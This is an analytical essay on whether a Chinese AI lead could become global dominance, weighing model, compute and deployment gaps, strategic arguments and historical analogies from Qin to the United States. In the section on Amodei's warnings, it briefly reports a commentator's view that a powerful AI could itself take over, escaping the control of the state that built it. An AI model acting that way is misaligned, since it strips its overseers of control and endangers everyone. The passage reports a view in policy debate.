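# Could a Chinese lead in AI become global dominance? The pathways and the obstacles

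## What regional hegemony, global dominance and an AI lead mean

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and since about 2024 many American writers have treated their competition as a contest for control of the future. They expect AI to speed up science, industry and war so much that whoever has the best systems first can outmatch everybody else. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the idea's rise to two 2024 essays, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the AI company OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, who heads its rival Anthropic. Both men had an American or allied lead in mind, but if their reasoning is sound, it should hold for China too, and a China that got ahead in AI could go on to dominate most of the world, not only East Asia. People disagree about whether China's leaders want this,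 and Mateusz found no clear statement from them either way. Whether China could do it is a separate question, and the answer depends on what is meant by "regional hegemony", "global dominance" and an "AI lead", which people use loosely.

### Hegemony, dominance and weaker kinds of power

Regional hegemony means that one state dominates its own part of the world and no neighbour or outside power can seriously challenge it there. The idea owes most to the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who in *The Gathering Storm* (2010) calls a state a hegemon when no other state has the military means to put up a serious fight against it. That makes it the only great power in its system, which may be a region or the whole globe. Mearsheimer counts one regional hegemon in modern history, the United States, and five great powers that tried and failed to become one: Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany,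 Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

A state has global dominance if it can impose its will on most other states, including great powers, in matters of vital interest to them, and they cannot stop it. Vital interests are roughly the things a government would fight over, such as its territory, its survival in office and its choice of allies. This is a weaker condition than Mearsheimer's global hegemony, because other great powers can still exist as long as they cannot block the dominant state on these matters.

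Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony is virtually impossible for any state, mainly because it is so hard to send armies across oceans and sustain them there. Another of his essays, *Can China Rise Peacefully?* in The National Interest, adds that nationalism makes even a minor country very hard to occupy and rule against its will. Both obstacles make conquest difficult, but a state might achieve dominance without conquest, by threatening opponents, disabling their forces, or controlling something they cannot do without. Mearsheimer's argument is therefore stronger against a world empire than against global dominance.

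Primacy means being the strongest state. It is much less than dominance, because a state can be the strongest by a wide margin and still fail to get its way. Mateusz gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples, though they are better evidence of how hard it is to remake a hostile country than of what the United States could have destroyed. Influence is weaker than primacy. Other governments weigh an influential state's wishes and often go along with them, but they can refuse and face consequences they are willing to accept. Prestige is admiration, which doesn't oblige other states to do anything.

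### Three cases

The United States around 1900 was a regional hegemon in the Americas but was not globally dominant. At independence in 1783 it was a weak country on the Atlantic seaboard. When President James Monroe told the European powers to stay out of the hemisphere in 1823, the country was still too weak to enforce the demand, as Mearsheimer notes in The National Interest. By the end of the century it could, and in 1898 Spain lost the last of its American colonies. No other power was then both able and willing to challenge the United States in the Americas, though Britain still held Canada and a string of Caribbean islands. Regional hegemony evidently does not require expelling every foreign power. Outside the Americas, US reach was modest, and Washington could not have dictated anything vital to Britain, Germany or Russia.

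The United States of the 1990s is harder to classify. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and a leaked Pentagon planning document from 1992 described the United States as the lone superpower and set out the aim of keeping it that way. Political scientists call such a world unipolar, and in it the strongest state need not worry about threats from other great powers (Mearsheimer 2019). The United States was undoubtedly the strongest state, and it could force small states to give way, as Serbia did over Kosovo in 1999. But Russia kept a nuclear arsenal able to destroy American cities, and when Washington sent aircraft carriers towards the Taiwan Strait in 1996, it warned China off but did not make Beijing drop its claim to the island. The United States falls outside the definition only because of the words "great powers included", and by less than one might think.

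*The United States and regional great power rivalry*, a working paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, uses a standard between regional hegemony and global dominance, which it calls the Mearsheimer test. A state passes if it predominates in its own region and can stop any other great power from dominating another. The paper concludes that the United States still passes in every region, though not in every subregion. That would no longer be true if China became the hegemon of East Asia, but this alone would not mean that China passed the test, let alone dominated the globe.

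A state whose companies sold AI to every hospital, bank and ministry in the world would have market share, a great deal of money, prestige and probably some influence. Whether it also had dominance would depend on what its government could do when a customer country refused its demands. If the customer can move to another supplier within a few months, the government has little to threaten it with. If the software runs on the seller's machines and nothing can replace it, switching it off would do real damage, and the customer may give way on a trade dispute or a vote at the United Nations. It is much less likely to give way on its territory or its alliances.

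China's leverage also depends on how its models are released. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with the hardware can run it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, where developers also release the training data and code. Most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. A foreign ministry that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing later decides, though China could still withhold updates, support and newer versions.

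### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are, in the words that Mateusz quotes, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor might never use those advantages. A decisive strategic advantage would be enough to achieve global dominance but is not strictly necessary, because a state could overrule most others on vital matters while a few places remained outside its control.

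Much of the argument about AI and world power fails to distinguish global dominance from lesser advantages. Mateusz describes two, either of which would be worth having. A state might be sure of winning a war against all its rivals but still expect sizable losses, or it might bargain from a stronger position without being able to dictate terms.

### Ahead in what?

An AI lead can mean three things. A lead in models means having the most capable AI systems, the best few of which at any time are called frontier models. A lead in compute means having more of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run those systems, and more of the processing power those chips supply. A lead in deployment means making more use of AI across an economy and an army.

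A country can lead in developing AI without leading in its use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* treats deployment as "fairly independent" of development and cites a Microsoft estimate of the share of people in each country who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which are not racing to build frontier models, were among the highest. The United States, which has the best models and the most compute, ranked twenty-fourth. This estimate is only a rough measure of deployment, and it excludes use in factories and armed forces. China, for example, leads in robots, according to Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index.

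A country's strength in AI models can also differ from its strength in compute, though the distinction is less clear-cut. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones with far less compute, partly by renting it abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The countries hosting those data centres have no frontier model of their own.

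Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and campaigns for tighter limits on Chinese access to chips, so its paper is advocacy by an interested party. Although the paper emphasizes models, Anthropic concedes that China could gain advantages that outweigh its weaker models if it worked near-frontier systems into its economy and security services faster and sold cheap AI abroad. The other two leads both depend on compute, because a company needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train its next system. A country short of chips will struggle to deploy AI on a large scale, however good its engineers are.

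### The gap in late 2026

American models lead and Chinese models follow by months. How many months depends on what one measures.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models by about three months. The comparison excludes unreleased models and closed Chinese models. The second omission may matter more from now on, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best work proprietary.

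Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those data end in about December 2025. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones. The difference is probably partly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

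The gap is wider in hacking, which has military uses. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, says the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, is at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

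Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026), says instead that the gap "has effectively closed", that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026. A gap that small can be consistent with a lag of months, because a few points of score can take months to make up. But the claim about trading the lead does conflict with Epoch's record, in which the Chinese lag never fell below four months. Epoch's index pools many tests, so it seems the safer guide to general capability. It is fair to conclude that China is close, but good evidence that it is level is hard to find.

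The gap may now be widening. For several years, the United States has used export controls, which ban or require licences for selling certain goods or technology abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends licensing to large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to this overseas computing power.

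By Raschka's way of counting, a lag grows by one day for every day without a new release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. A laboratory that is 64 days behind at each release will be about eight months behind just before the next one if it releases every six months, and about 14 months behind if it releases once a year. Other Chinese laboratories may publish something better in between.

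American companies are also blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes distillation as a way for Chinese developers to get round the chip controls. One of The Business Times' sources partly blames the new safeguards for a delay to Zhipu's next flagship model. But the restrictions also give Chinese developers a reason to make their models more efficient, and Zhipu has released a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times the size.

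### How China could get ahead, and by how much

A Chinese lead in models is therefore an assumption, and a Chinese lead in compute is a bigger one. Both are conceivable, because Washington could relax its export controls or fail to enforce them. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, this lets China nearly catch up with the United States. Chinese labs use smuggled and rented chips, continue to distill American models, and use those models to help build their own.

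Or chips could stop being the main constraint. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese organisations now employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32% for American ones. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power stations and revives its manufacturing. A lead in deployment looks the most likely of the three, since China could gain it with models slightly worse than America's.

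The length of a lead matters as much as its kind. Wang doubts that AI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that is behind "but not by years" can follow closely, and the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself either. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union did not submit in that time. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy piece, replies that being first with the bomb mattered a great deal during a world war and perhaps much less in the Cold War.

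A lead of a few months gives a country time to use software before its rivals have anything similar, for instance to find and exploit flaws in their networks, but not enough time to build a fleet. A lead of years could be used to build factories and weapons and train forces, and Anthropic regards 12 to 24 months as an enormous advantage. US models have led China's by between four and 14 months since 2023, yet China can still refuse US demands on every matter of vital interest. This is decent evidence that a Chinese lead of the same length would not gain China much, though it comes from weaker systems than today's. If progress keeps accelerating, a six-month lead will mean a larger difference in capability than it did in 2023.

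## The argument that a Chinese AI lead would become global dominance

People who warn that China could use AI to dominate the world usually leave out some of the steps. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. China gains a lead of a given size in AI.
2. China converts that lead into military, economic or political power.
3. The power reaches beyond East Asia.
4. Other states cannot catch up, deter China or combine against it in time.
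5. The position that China then holds lasts.

If all five are true, China can overrule most other states on vital matters and keep doing so. If any one is false, China would have something less than global dominance. Its lead might not bring it much power, as the American lead so far has not. If China ran East Asia but could not coerce Brazil or Germany, it would be a regional hegemon. If other states could catch up or band together in time, they could refuse Chinese demands. China's dominance could also be brief, like that of Napoleon, who controlled most of continental Europe in 1810 and was in exile four years later.

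### How the odds multiply

As an illustration, if the five premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17% (0.7⁵). Someone who finds each premise likely should therefore still consider the conclusion unlikely.

The premises are linked, mainly through the size of the lead. A small lead is easier to gain than a large one but harder to turn into dominance. As an illustration with invented odds, if China had a 50% chance of a six-month lead and each later step then had a 30% chance, the overall chance of dominance would be 0.4%. If it had only a 10% chance of a five-year lead but each later step had a 90% chance, the overall chance would be nearly 7%. On these odds, almost all the risk comes from the five-year lead, although China is much less likely to gain it.

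The overall chance of dominance is higher if China can pursue several pathways at once. It might try to turn its AI lead into military force, economic dependence and access to foreign computer networks, and one success would be enough. If the three attempts share only the first premise, and each of the other premises has an independent 70% chance of holding in each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 39%. But the attempts probably share obstacles. A coalition able to resist Chinese armed force might also be able to resist Chinese economic pressure. If premises 4 and 5 also hold or fail for all three attempts together, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 30%.

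### Two roads out of East Asia

*China Has Two Paths To Global Domination* (Sullivan and Brands, 2020) deals mostly with the third premise. Hal Brands is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jake Sullivan became President Joe Biden's national security adviser the following year. They wrote before the present AI boom and mention AI only as one of several technologies in which China could come to lead.

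In one pathway, China dominates its own region and uses it as a base, roughly as the United States did in the Americas before it became a world power. China would have to gain a veto over its neighbours' security and economic choices, break up America's Asian alliances and push American forces back beyond the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. It would not have to occupy its neighbours, except perhaps Taiwan. As long as American forces stay, China must devote money and attention to defending its own coast, and its neighbours have a reason to resist.

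Sullivan and Brands doubt that this will work. The United States never faced a strong regional power allied to an even stronger one, as China does with Japan. It also had fewer rivals nearby, and no superpower regarded it as the main threat. By bidding for the region, China would be choosing a high-technology military contest of the kind Americans tend to win, and might drive its neighbours closer to Washington. By 2020 Chinese pressure and inducements had shifted the Philippines and Thailand somewhat towards China but backfired in Australia and Japan.

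The other path is for China to expand its influence westward. It would accept for the time being that it could not expel the United States from the Western Pacific, and would instead put itself at the centre of the world's trade, technology and institutions. Its means would include the Belt and Road Initiative (Beijing's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad), Chinese digital networks, and a larger say in technical standards and United Nations bodies. This strategy rests on the assumptions that economic and technological power counts for more than military power in world leadership, and that a state can lead the world without controlling its own region. If both are right, China could outflank the American position in Asia and eventually make it untenable without a fight.

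Sullivan and Brands have doubts about this path too, since China has few allies. They think it is less able than the United States to provide things that benefit other countries as well as itself, partly because it is weaker and partly because of its political system. European governments were already tiring of its trade practices, and democracies tend to distrust a powerful autocracy whatever it does. Sullivan and Brands think Beijing is pursuing both paths to some extent, and that it may fail on both if its economy or political system falters or its rivals respond well. The two paths also compete for money, since what China spends on missiles cannot pay for infrastructure in Pakistan.

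An AI lead could help China on either road, by giving it better weapons for the Pacific or better products to sell to everyone else. But even if China succeeded on the western road, it would probably have something weaker than global dominance. That road is modelled on American leadership after 1945, which the Soviet Union defied for more than four decades. To dominate, China would need a way to force countries that declined to follow it to comply.

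### Amodei's and Anthropic's warnings

Amodei fears that powerful AI might give one country the force to dominate the world. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", tens of millions of copies of an AI more capable than any Nobel prizewinner. If one country's military controlled this and no other country had an equivalent, he writes, the others would be like mice at war with humans. He thinks the outcome could be a totalitarian dictatorship over the whole world, and he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might bring it about.

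Amodei lists four tools for turning an AI lead into dominance. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones might beat any army. AI surveillance could break into any computer system and make sense of the world's communications. AI propaganda, delivered by a personal assistant with years of information about its user, could reshape that person's opinions. The fourth is strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

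He also explains why other states might not recover. They would need comparable AI to counter drones with their own drones and hackers with better defences, but the leader may pull steadily further ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would protect them. Such a regime might also last longer than today's autocracies, which depend on people who sometimes refuse to carry out cruel orders, because autocrats with powerful AI would no longer need those people.

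This is a serious attempt to support premises 2 to 5, but it covers an extreme case, because having "no equivalent" is a far larger gap than being a few months behind. Amodei is more specific in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that a nation three years behind could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He does not show that a one-year lead would have the same effect. It might if it grew quickly, but the American lead has not grown quickly since 2023. However, for most of that period AI did far less of the research than it does now, so the record may be a poor guide to the next few years.

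Amodei also allows for another outcome, in which several autocratic blocs each have powerful AI and none can overpower the others. That would be terrible for the people living in them, but no bloc would have global dominance.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that whoever controlled such a system could take over, and expects that it would rapidly improve itself, which would make even a short lead more valuable. But Mowshowitz also thinks the AI itself could take over. Premise 2 therefore also requires Beijing to keep control of its AI. Mowshowitz adds that the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

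Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese laboratories, but its *2028* paper is more restrained. It describes a near-tie that gives China influence over part of the world economy, which is well short of a Chinese-run world. The introduction describes Chinese companies catching up with America "and even overtaking" it, but in the detailed version of that scenario they are still a few months behind. China does well because it puts slightly weaker models to work faster, its hackers get into important infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres, especially in poorer countries, with cheap models that are good enough. This gives the Chinese leadership "significant influence over those markets".

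An actual Chinese lead would be harder to reach, judging by an analysis Anthropic cites, in which Huawei's chips supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. Its argument does not establish premise 5.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the leading country in AI "will shape the 21st-century global order". That could mean anything from writing technical standards to telling other countries what to do. His remarks on manufacturing are more useful. China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. China might therefore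 use the same AI to build many more ships and weapons than the United States could. If so, the small gains the United States has made from its own AI lead are weaker evidence about what China could do with one.

Other companies besides Anthropic have an interest in this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that America had to win "the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen argued against safety regulation by citing the prospect of Chinese global dominance. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false.

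### The sceptics' case

Panickssery complains in *China Derangement Syndrome* that such warnings conflate three fears. China might overthrow the American government, perhaps while taking over the rest of the world. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, as many have copied America's. Or it might make its own regime so secure that the United States could never topple it. Only the overthrow of foreign governments comes close to global dominance, because countries that copy China out of admiration can stop, and a regime that nobody can topple may still leave other countries alone.

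The distinction is a good one and rebuts many loose claims about whose "values" will win, but it doesn't rebut Amodei's argument. Panickssery thinks Amodei is referring to the security of the Chinese regime, but the passage Panickssery quotes as evidence ends just before Amodei turns to power over other countries.

Panickssery then argues that the fear of overthrow has no basis in China's record. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases. China spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and, according to Panickssery, has never attacked a country it did not border.

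Commenters on a forum copy of *China Derangement Syndrome* found this argument weak. One pointed out that a state can conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour after another, and that the post never mentions Taiwan. Another listed China's wars since 1949, in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, and said China had fought no distant wars because it lacked the means. A third noted that the admiral Zheng He had invaded Sri Lanka. Panickssery partly concedes the point about means, noting that a European who dismissed America in 1895 because it had almost no army would soon have regretted it. China's single overseas base still matters because, whatever China intends, it would have to build or borrow almost everything it needed to fight far from home.

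Scholars disagree about what China wants. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) concludes from 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches that China's aims are limited. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) published replies in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*. The five premises are about what China could do rather than what it wants, and aims can grow with power.

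The sceptics have a stronger argument about capability, which is that nobody has described how China would achieve global dominance. Roggeveen (2025), in *Worried About China's Rise?*, points out the "ifs", "coulds" and "mights" in a later passage by Brands about Chinese threats to American democracy. He notes that even Brands accepts that China may never be able to invade the United States. Roggeveen expects the weaker countries of mainland Southeast Asia to bow to Beijing, and sees this already happening in Cambodia and Laos. Farther away, he finds Chinese dominance hard to imagine even if the Americans left, because India, Russia and Japan are nearby and have a vital interest in preventing it. In an interview with Sachdeva, in *China’s rise ‘a choice we don’t get to make’*, he expects China to become the leading power in Asia but leaves open whether it will become the dominant one.

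Roggeveen does not consider AI, and Amodei would presumably reply that AI would close the gap. The gap is wide, because if China cannot subdue its own neighbourhood without AI, it must either use AI to do so or find a way around, such as the western route Sullivan and Brands describe.

Evan Medeiros, who worked on Asia at the White House under President Barack Obama, agrees in *Will China Dominate the Future?* that nobody in Asia wants to live under Chinese dominance. He also describes how Beijing tries to prevent an alliance against it. China is the largest trading partner of some 150 countries, and it uses their dependence to discourage them from joining blocs against it. Even if India and Japan are determined to resist, many of the countries they need may not join them.

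## How earlier regional powers gained global reach

Mearsheimer rules out global hegemony mainly because of what he calls the stopping power of water. Large armies move fairly easily over land, especially open plains, but the think tank Defense Priorities explains that oceans are formidable obstacles to them. Scholars also describe a loss-of-strength gradient, in which a state's power shrinks with distance from home.

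Regional hegemony still matters a great deal in this theory because a state with no dangerous neighbours can use its forces elsewhere. Mearsheimer writes in The National Interest that regional hegemons are "free to roam around the globe". For the same reason, each tries to stop other states from dominating their own regions. On this account, a China that dominated East Asia would have global reach, and could send forces to Africa or the Caribbean and make trouble for the United States there. It would not have global dominance, because it could not subdue distant great powers.

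Water is less of a barrier to a state with allies on the far side. The armies that landed in Normandy in 1944 sailed from Britain rather than directly from the United States. Mearsheimer's argument applies most strongly to a state that has to cross an ocean without allies.

### The United States, 1823 to 1945

Before Monroe's 1823 warning to the European powers, the United States had bought Louisiana from France and Florida from Spain. It annexed Texas in 1845, went to war with Mexico the next year and took what is now the American southwest. By 1853 it held all the land of today's 48 adjoining states, much of it seized from Native Americans. The Hoover Institution, introducing Sean Mirski's book *We May Dominate the World*, describes how Americans pushed their European rivals out of the hemisphere after the Civil War while repeatedly landing troops in neighbouring countries.

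Mearsheimer and Walt (2016), in *Offshore Balancing*, call the United States the luckiest great power in modern history. It was lucky partly because European governments had more pressing concerns and, as Sullivan and Brands note, thought American support was worth making concessions for. In 1901, for instance, Britain gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America.

The war of 1898 gave the United States the Philippines and dominance in the Caribbean, but global reach came more than four decades later. In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers. By 1945 about 12 million Americans were in uniform, and the country made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and held well over half of its monetary gold. The Second World War had killed about 400,000 Americans and some 27 million Soviet citizens. It had also wrecked German and Japanese industry and left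 Britain deep in debt. The US position in 1945 therefore owed a lot to the damage the war had done to the other major powers, as well as to the country's own enormous growth.

A secure home region made the new commitments affordable. Sullivan and Brands quote a bipartisan Cold War commission, which concluded that if the United States had to defend itself near its own borders, it would have to permanently increase defence spending and give up important commitments elsewhere.

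America's partners in Western Europe also wanted its presence. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the American position there after 1945 an "empire by invitation", because European governments, afraid of the Soviet Union and short of money, asked Washington for aid and protection. They had a choice of patron, and they chose the distant United States over the Soviet Union, whose army was nearby. The Marshall Plan supplied about $13 billion from 1948, and the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 made the promise of protection formal. The United States therefore got bases across the Atlantic without conquering the countries that hosted them.

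### Britain, which never ruled its own region

Britain gained a worldwide empire without becoming the hegemon of Europe, so regional hegemony is not necessary for global reach. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, attributes Britain's rise to trade and industry, which made it rich while the continental powers ruined one another in war. Those powers needed large armies to conquer or to avoid conquest, and they often ran their economies to serve the army. The sea and the Royal Navy protected Britain from invasion, so it needed only a small army.

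Britain paid others to do much of the fighting on land. During the wars against France between 1793 and 1815, it gave its allies about £66 million in subsidies, which it could afford because it taxed heavily and investors trusted it to repay its loans. By the early 1920s, its empire covered about a quarter of the world's land.

Even so, Britain did not have global dominance. In 1864 it wanted to stop Prussia and Austria from taking Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark, but it had no army able to do so and no ally willing to help, and Denmark lost both duchies. Britain ruled India but could not get its way a short voyage from its own coast. Sullivan and Brands's western road might leave China in roughly the same position, with great influence far away and an unsolved problem nearby. But Britain's neighbours were also balancing against one another, and no outside superpower had joined them.

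### The bids that failed

Napoleonic France came closest to dominating Europe. At its height in 1810 it had a conscript army, a reformed tax system and a commander who was good at isolating his enemies and fighting them one at a time. But it depended heavily on allies and conquered peoples. About half of the roughly 600,000 men who invaded Russia in 1812 were not French, and after the invasion failed, Prussia and Austria changed sides.

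Germany tried twice to dominate Europe, and the United States helped stop it both times. American troops joined the First World War in 1917, when Germany looked as if it might win, and the Second at the end of 1941, when German forces held most of the continent. Japan's attempt to dominate Asia, which Mearsheimer dates from 1937 to 1945, ended in a war against the United States, which built about four times as many aircraft. The Soviet Union's attempt failed during the Cold War, when American forces stayed in Europe and Asia to contain it.

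Mearsheimer and Walt want the United States to keep checking rising powers, but more cheaply. Under their strategy of offshore balancing, it would leave the task to countries in Europe, Northeast Asia and the Persian Gulf, and step in only when those countries could not cope.

None of these five states finished subduing its own region, so their histories do not show how hard it would have been to then gain global reach. They are better evidence about the effort to dominate a region, and they suggest that local resistance is often not enough to stop it. In each case, a power on the edge of the region or outside it, such as Britain, Russia or the United States, did much to stop the expanding state. China would face such a power from the start.

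### Qin, which conquered everyone

Chinese history provides the best-documented counterexample to the idea that balances of power always reassert themselves. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares early modern Europe with the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC. In both systems, independent states fought, made alliances and checked would-be conquerors. For about three centuries Chinese politics looked much like Europe's, with one ambitious state after another rising and falling. Then Qin, a fairly weak state on the western edge, defeated all the others and founded an empire.

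From 356 BC Qin carried out reforms that let its government reach individual households. It gave land to the registered male population and taxed most of what they produced above subsistence. It introduced universal conscription, rewarded victorious soldiers with land and honours, and punished deserters with torture or death. Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and it won 47 of those 51.

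The other states rarely united against Qin. It fought 51 wars but faced only eight allied responses, five of which it defeated or broke up. The six states it threatened were fighting one another for territory, and for decades one of them, Qi, looked at least as dangerous as Qin. Qin also used deception and bribery to break up alliances. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi, but gave him only six after he did. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back. Qin then bribed officials to spread a rumour that the commander wanted his king's throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart.

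By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the Warring States system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. Qin conquered them one by one between 230 and 221 BC.

Hui argues that Napoleon failed where Qin succeeded partly because French methods were so new that everyone recognised the threat. Qin had merely applied familiar reforms more thoroughly than its rivals. It could also absorb conquered states more easily, because they had working bureaucracies it could turn into prefectures and counties.

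Qin's case shows that balancing can fail even when every state involved wants to survive. It is weaker evidence that China could do the same to the modern world. Qin's rivals were its neighbours or its neighbours' neighbours, and it advanced by taking nearby land and using it as a base for the next attack. It never had to cross an ocean or face rivals with nuclear weapons. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, 15 years after unification, although the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire.

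### Using a technology against inventing it

Qin copied many of its reforms from the state of Wei, which gained less from them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about industrial technology in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has so many uses that it eventually changes most of an economy. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its own economy gains the most from it, even if another country invented it.

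In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead in the industrial revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through the whole economy, rather than to cotton, the fastest-growing new industry. The older view is that a country rises by dominating such an industry. In the late 19th century Germany had the most admired chemists, but the United States gained more in productivity by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States then pulled ahead because more of its businesses used computers.

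Spreading a technology takes many ordinary engineers, so Ding gives the most weight to training. Britain had mechanics' institutes that gave evening lectures, and the United States later had computer science degrees.

If Ding is right, a Chinese lead in models alone would do little for China's economic power. General-purpose technologies have taken decades to raise productivity, while leads in models have lasted months. A rival could stay half a year behind in models and still gain more from AI by using it in more offices and factories. China would help its rivals do this if it kept publishing the weights of its best models. Ding's theory is about economic growth, though, and barely covers faster uses of a lead, such as hacking.

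Ding expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI, because China trails in training software engineers and in getting businesses to adopt digital tools. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, gives some reason to doubt this, because China is deploying robots on a large scale to keep its manufacturing advantage while American factories are automating more slowly. They could both be right, and much would then depend on whether AI's largest gains come in software and services or in manufacturing. Williams also sees a weakness in China's research funding, because local governments supplied two-thirds of the country's science and technology funding in 2022 and their income from property and taxes has been falling.

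*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, collects several objections to his theory. Daniel Drezner complains that it works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that patent records can give early signs. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that not every country that spreads technology well becomes a hegemon. They also ask whether AI differs from steam and electricity because it replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own spread. This seems the most serious objection. If AI systems can do the engineering needed to install more AI, a country might need far fewer trained engineers and much less time to adopt it widely, and a lead in models would matter more than it has in the past.

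### How China compares

China's home region is less secure than America's was, though its land borders are safer than they used to be. The Soviet Union was China's main threat in the 1970s, and Russia is now a partner. But India is a nuclear-armed rival with a disputed border, and the two countries came close to fighting over it in 1987 (Tellis, *Pursuing Global Reach*, 2019). To the east are Japan and the American forces based there and in South Korea, which have numbered about 80,000 troops in recent years. India, Japan and the American forces all tie down Chinese forces that could otherwise be sent abroad.

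China has no exhausted rivals either. The United States, Japan, India and the large European economies are all intact, and it is hard to imagine a great-power war that would ruin them and spare China. Russia has lost many soldiers and weapons in Ukraine, but this mostly makes it a weaker partner for China.

China does have the industry, with nearly 30% of world manufacturing, far more than any other country but well below the American share in 1945. Scholars disagree about how much power this represents. David Kang, another of Ding's reviewers, notes that with four times as many people, China needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that efficiency matters as well as size, because a government with a huge population has to spend more on welfare and internal security. He puts China's economy at about 65% of America's, below the 71%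 that Japan reached in the 1990s. But China's economy is already larger than America's when measured at Chinese prices, which are what its government pays for ships and missiles.

China has used some of that industry to build sea power. Sullivan and Brands count more naval vessels launched by China between 2014 and 2018 than there were in the German, Indian, Spanish and British navies combined. Britain and the United States also had friendly or subject ports around the world, which take longer to acquire than ships.

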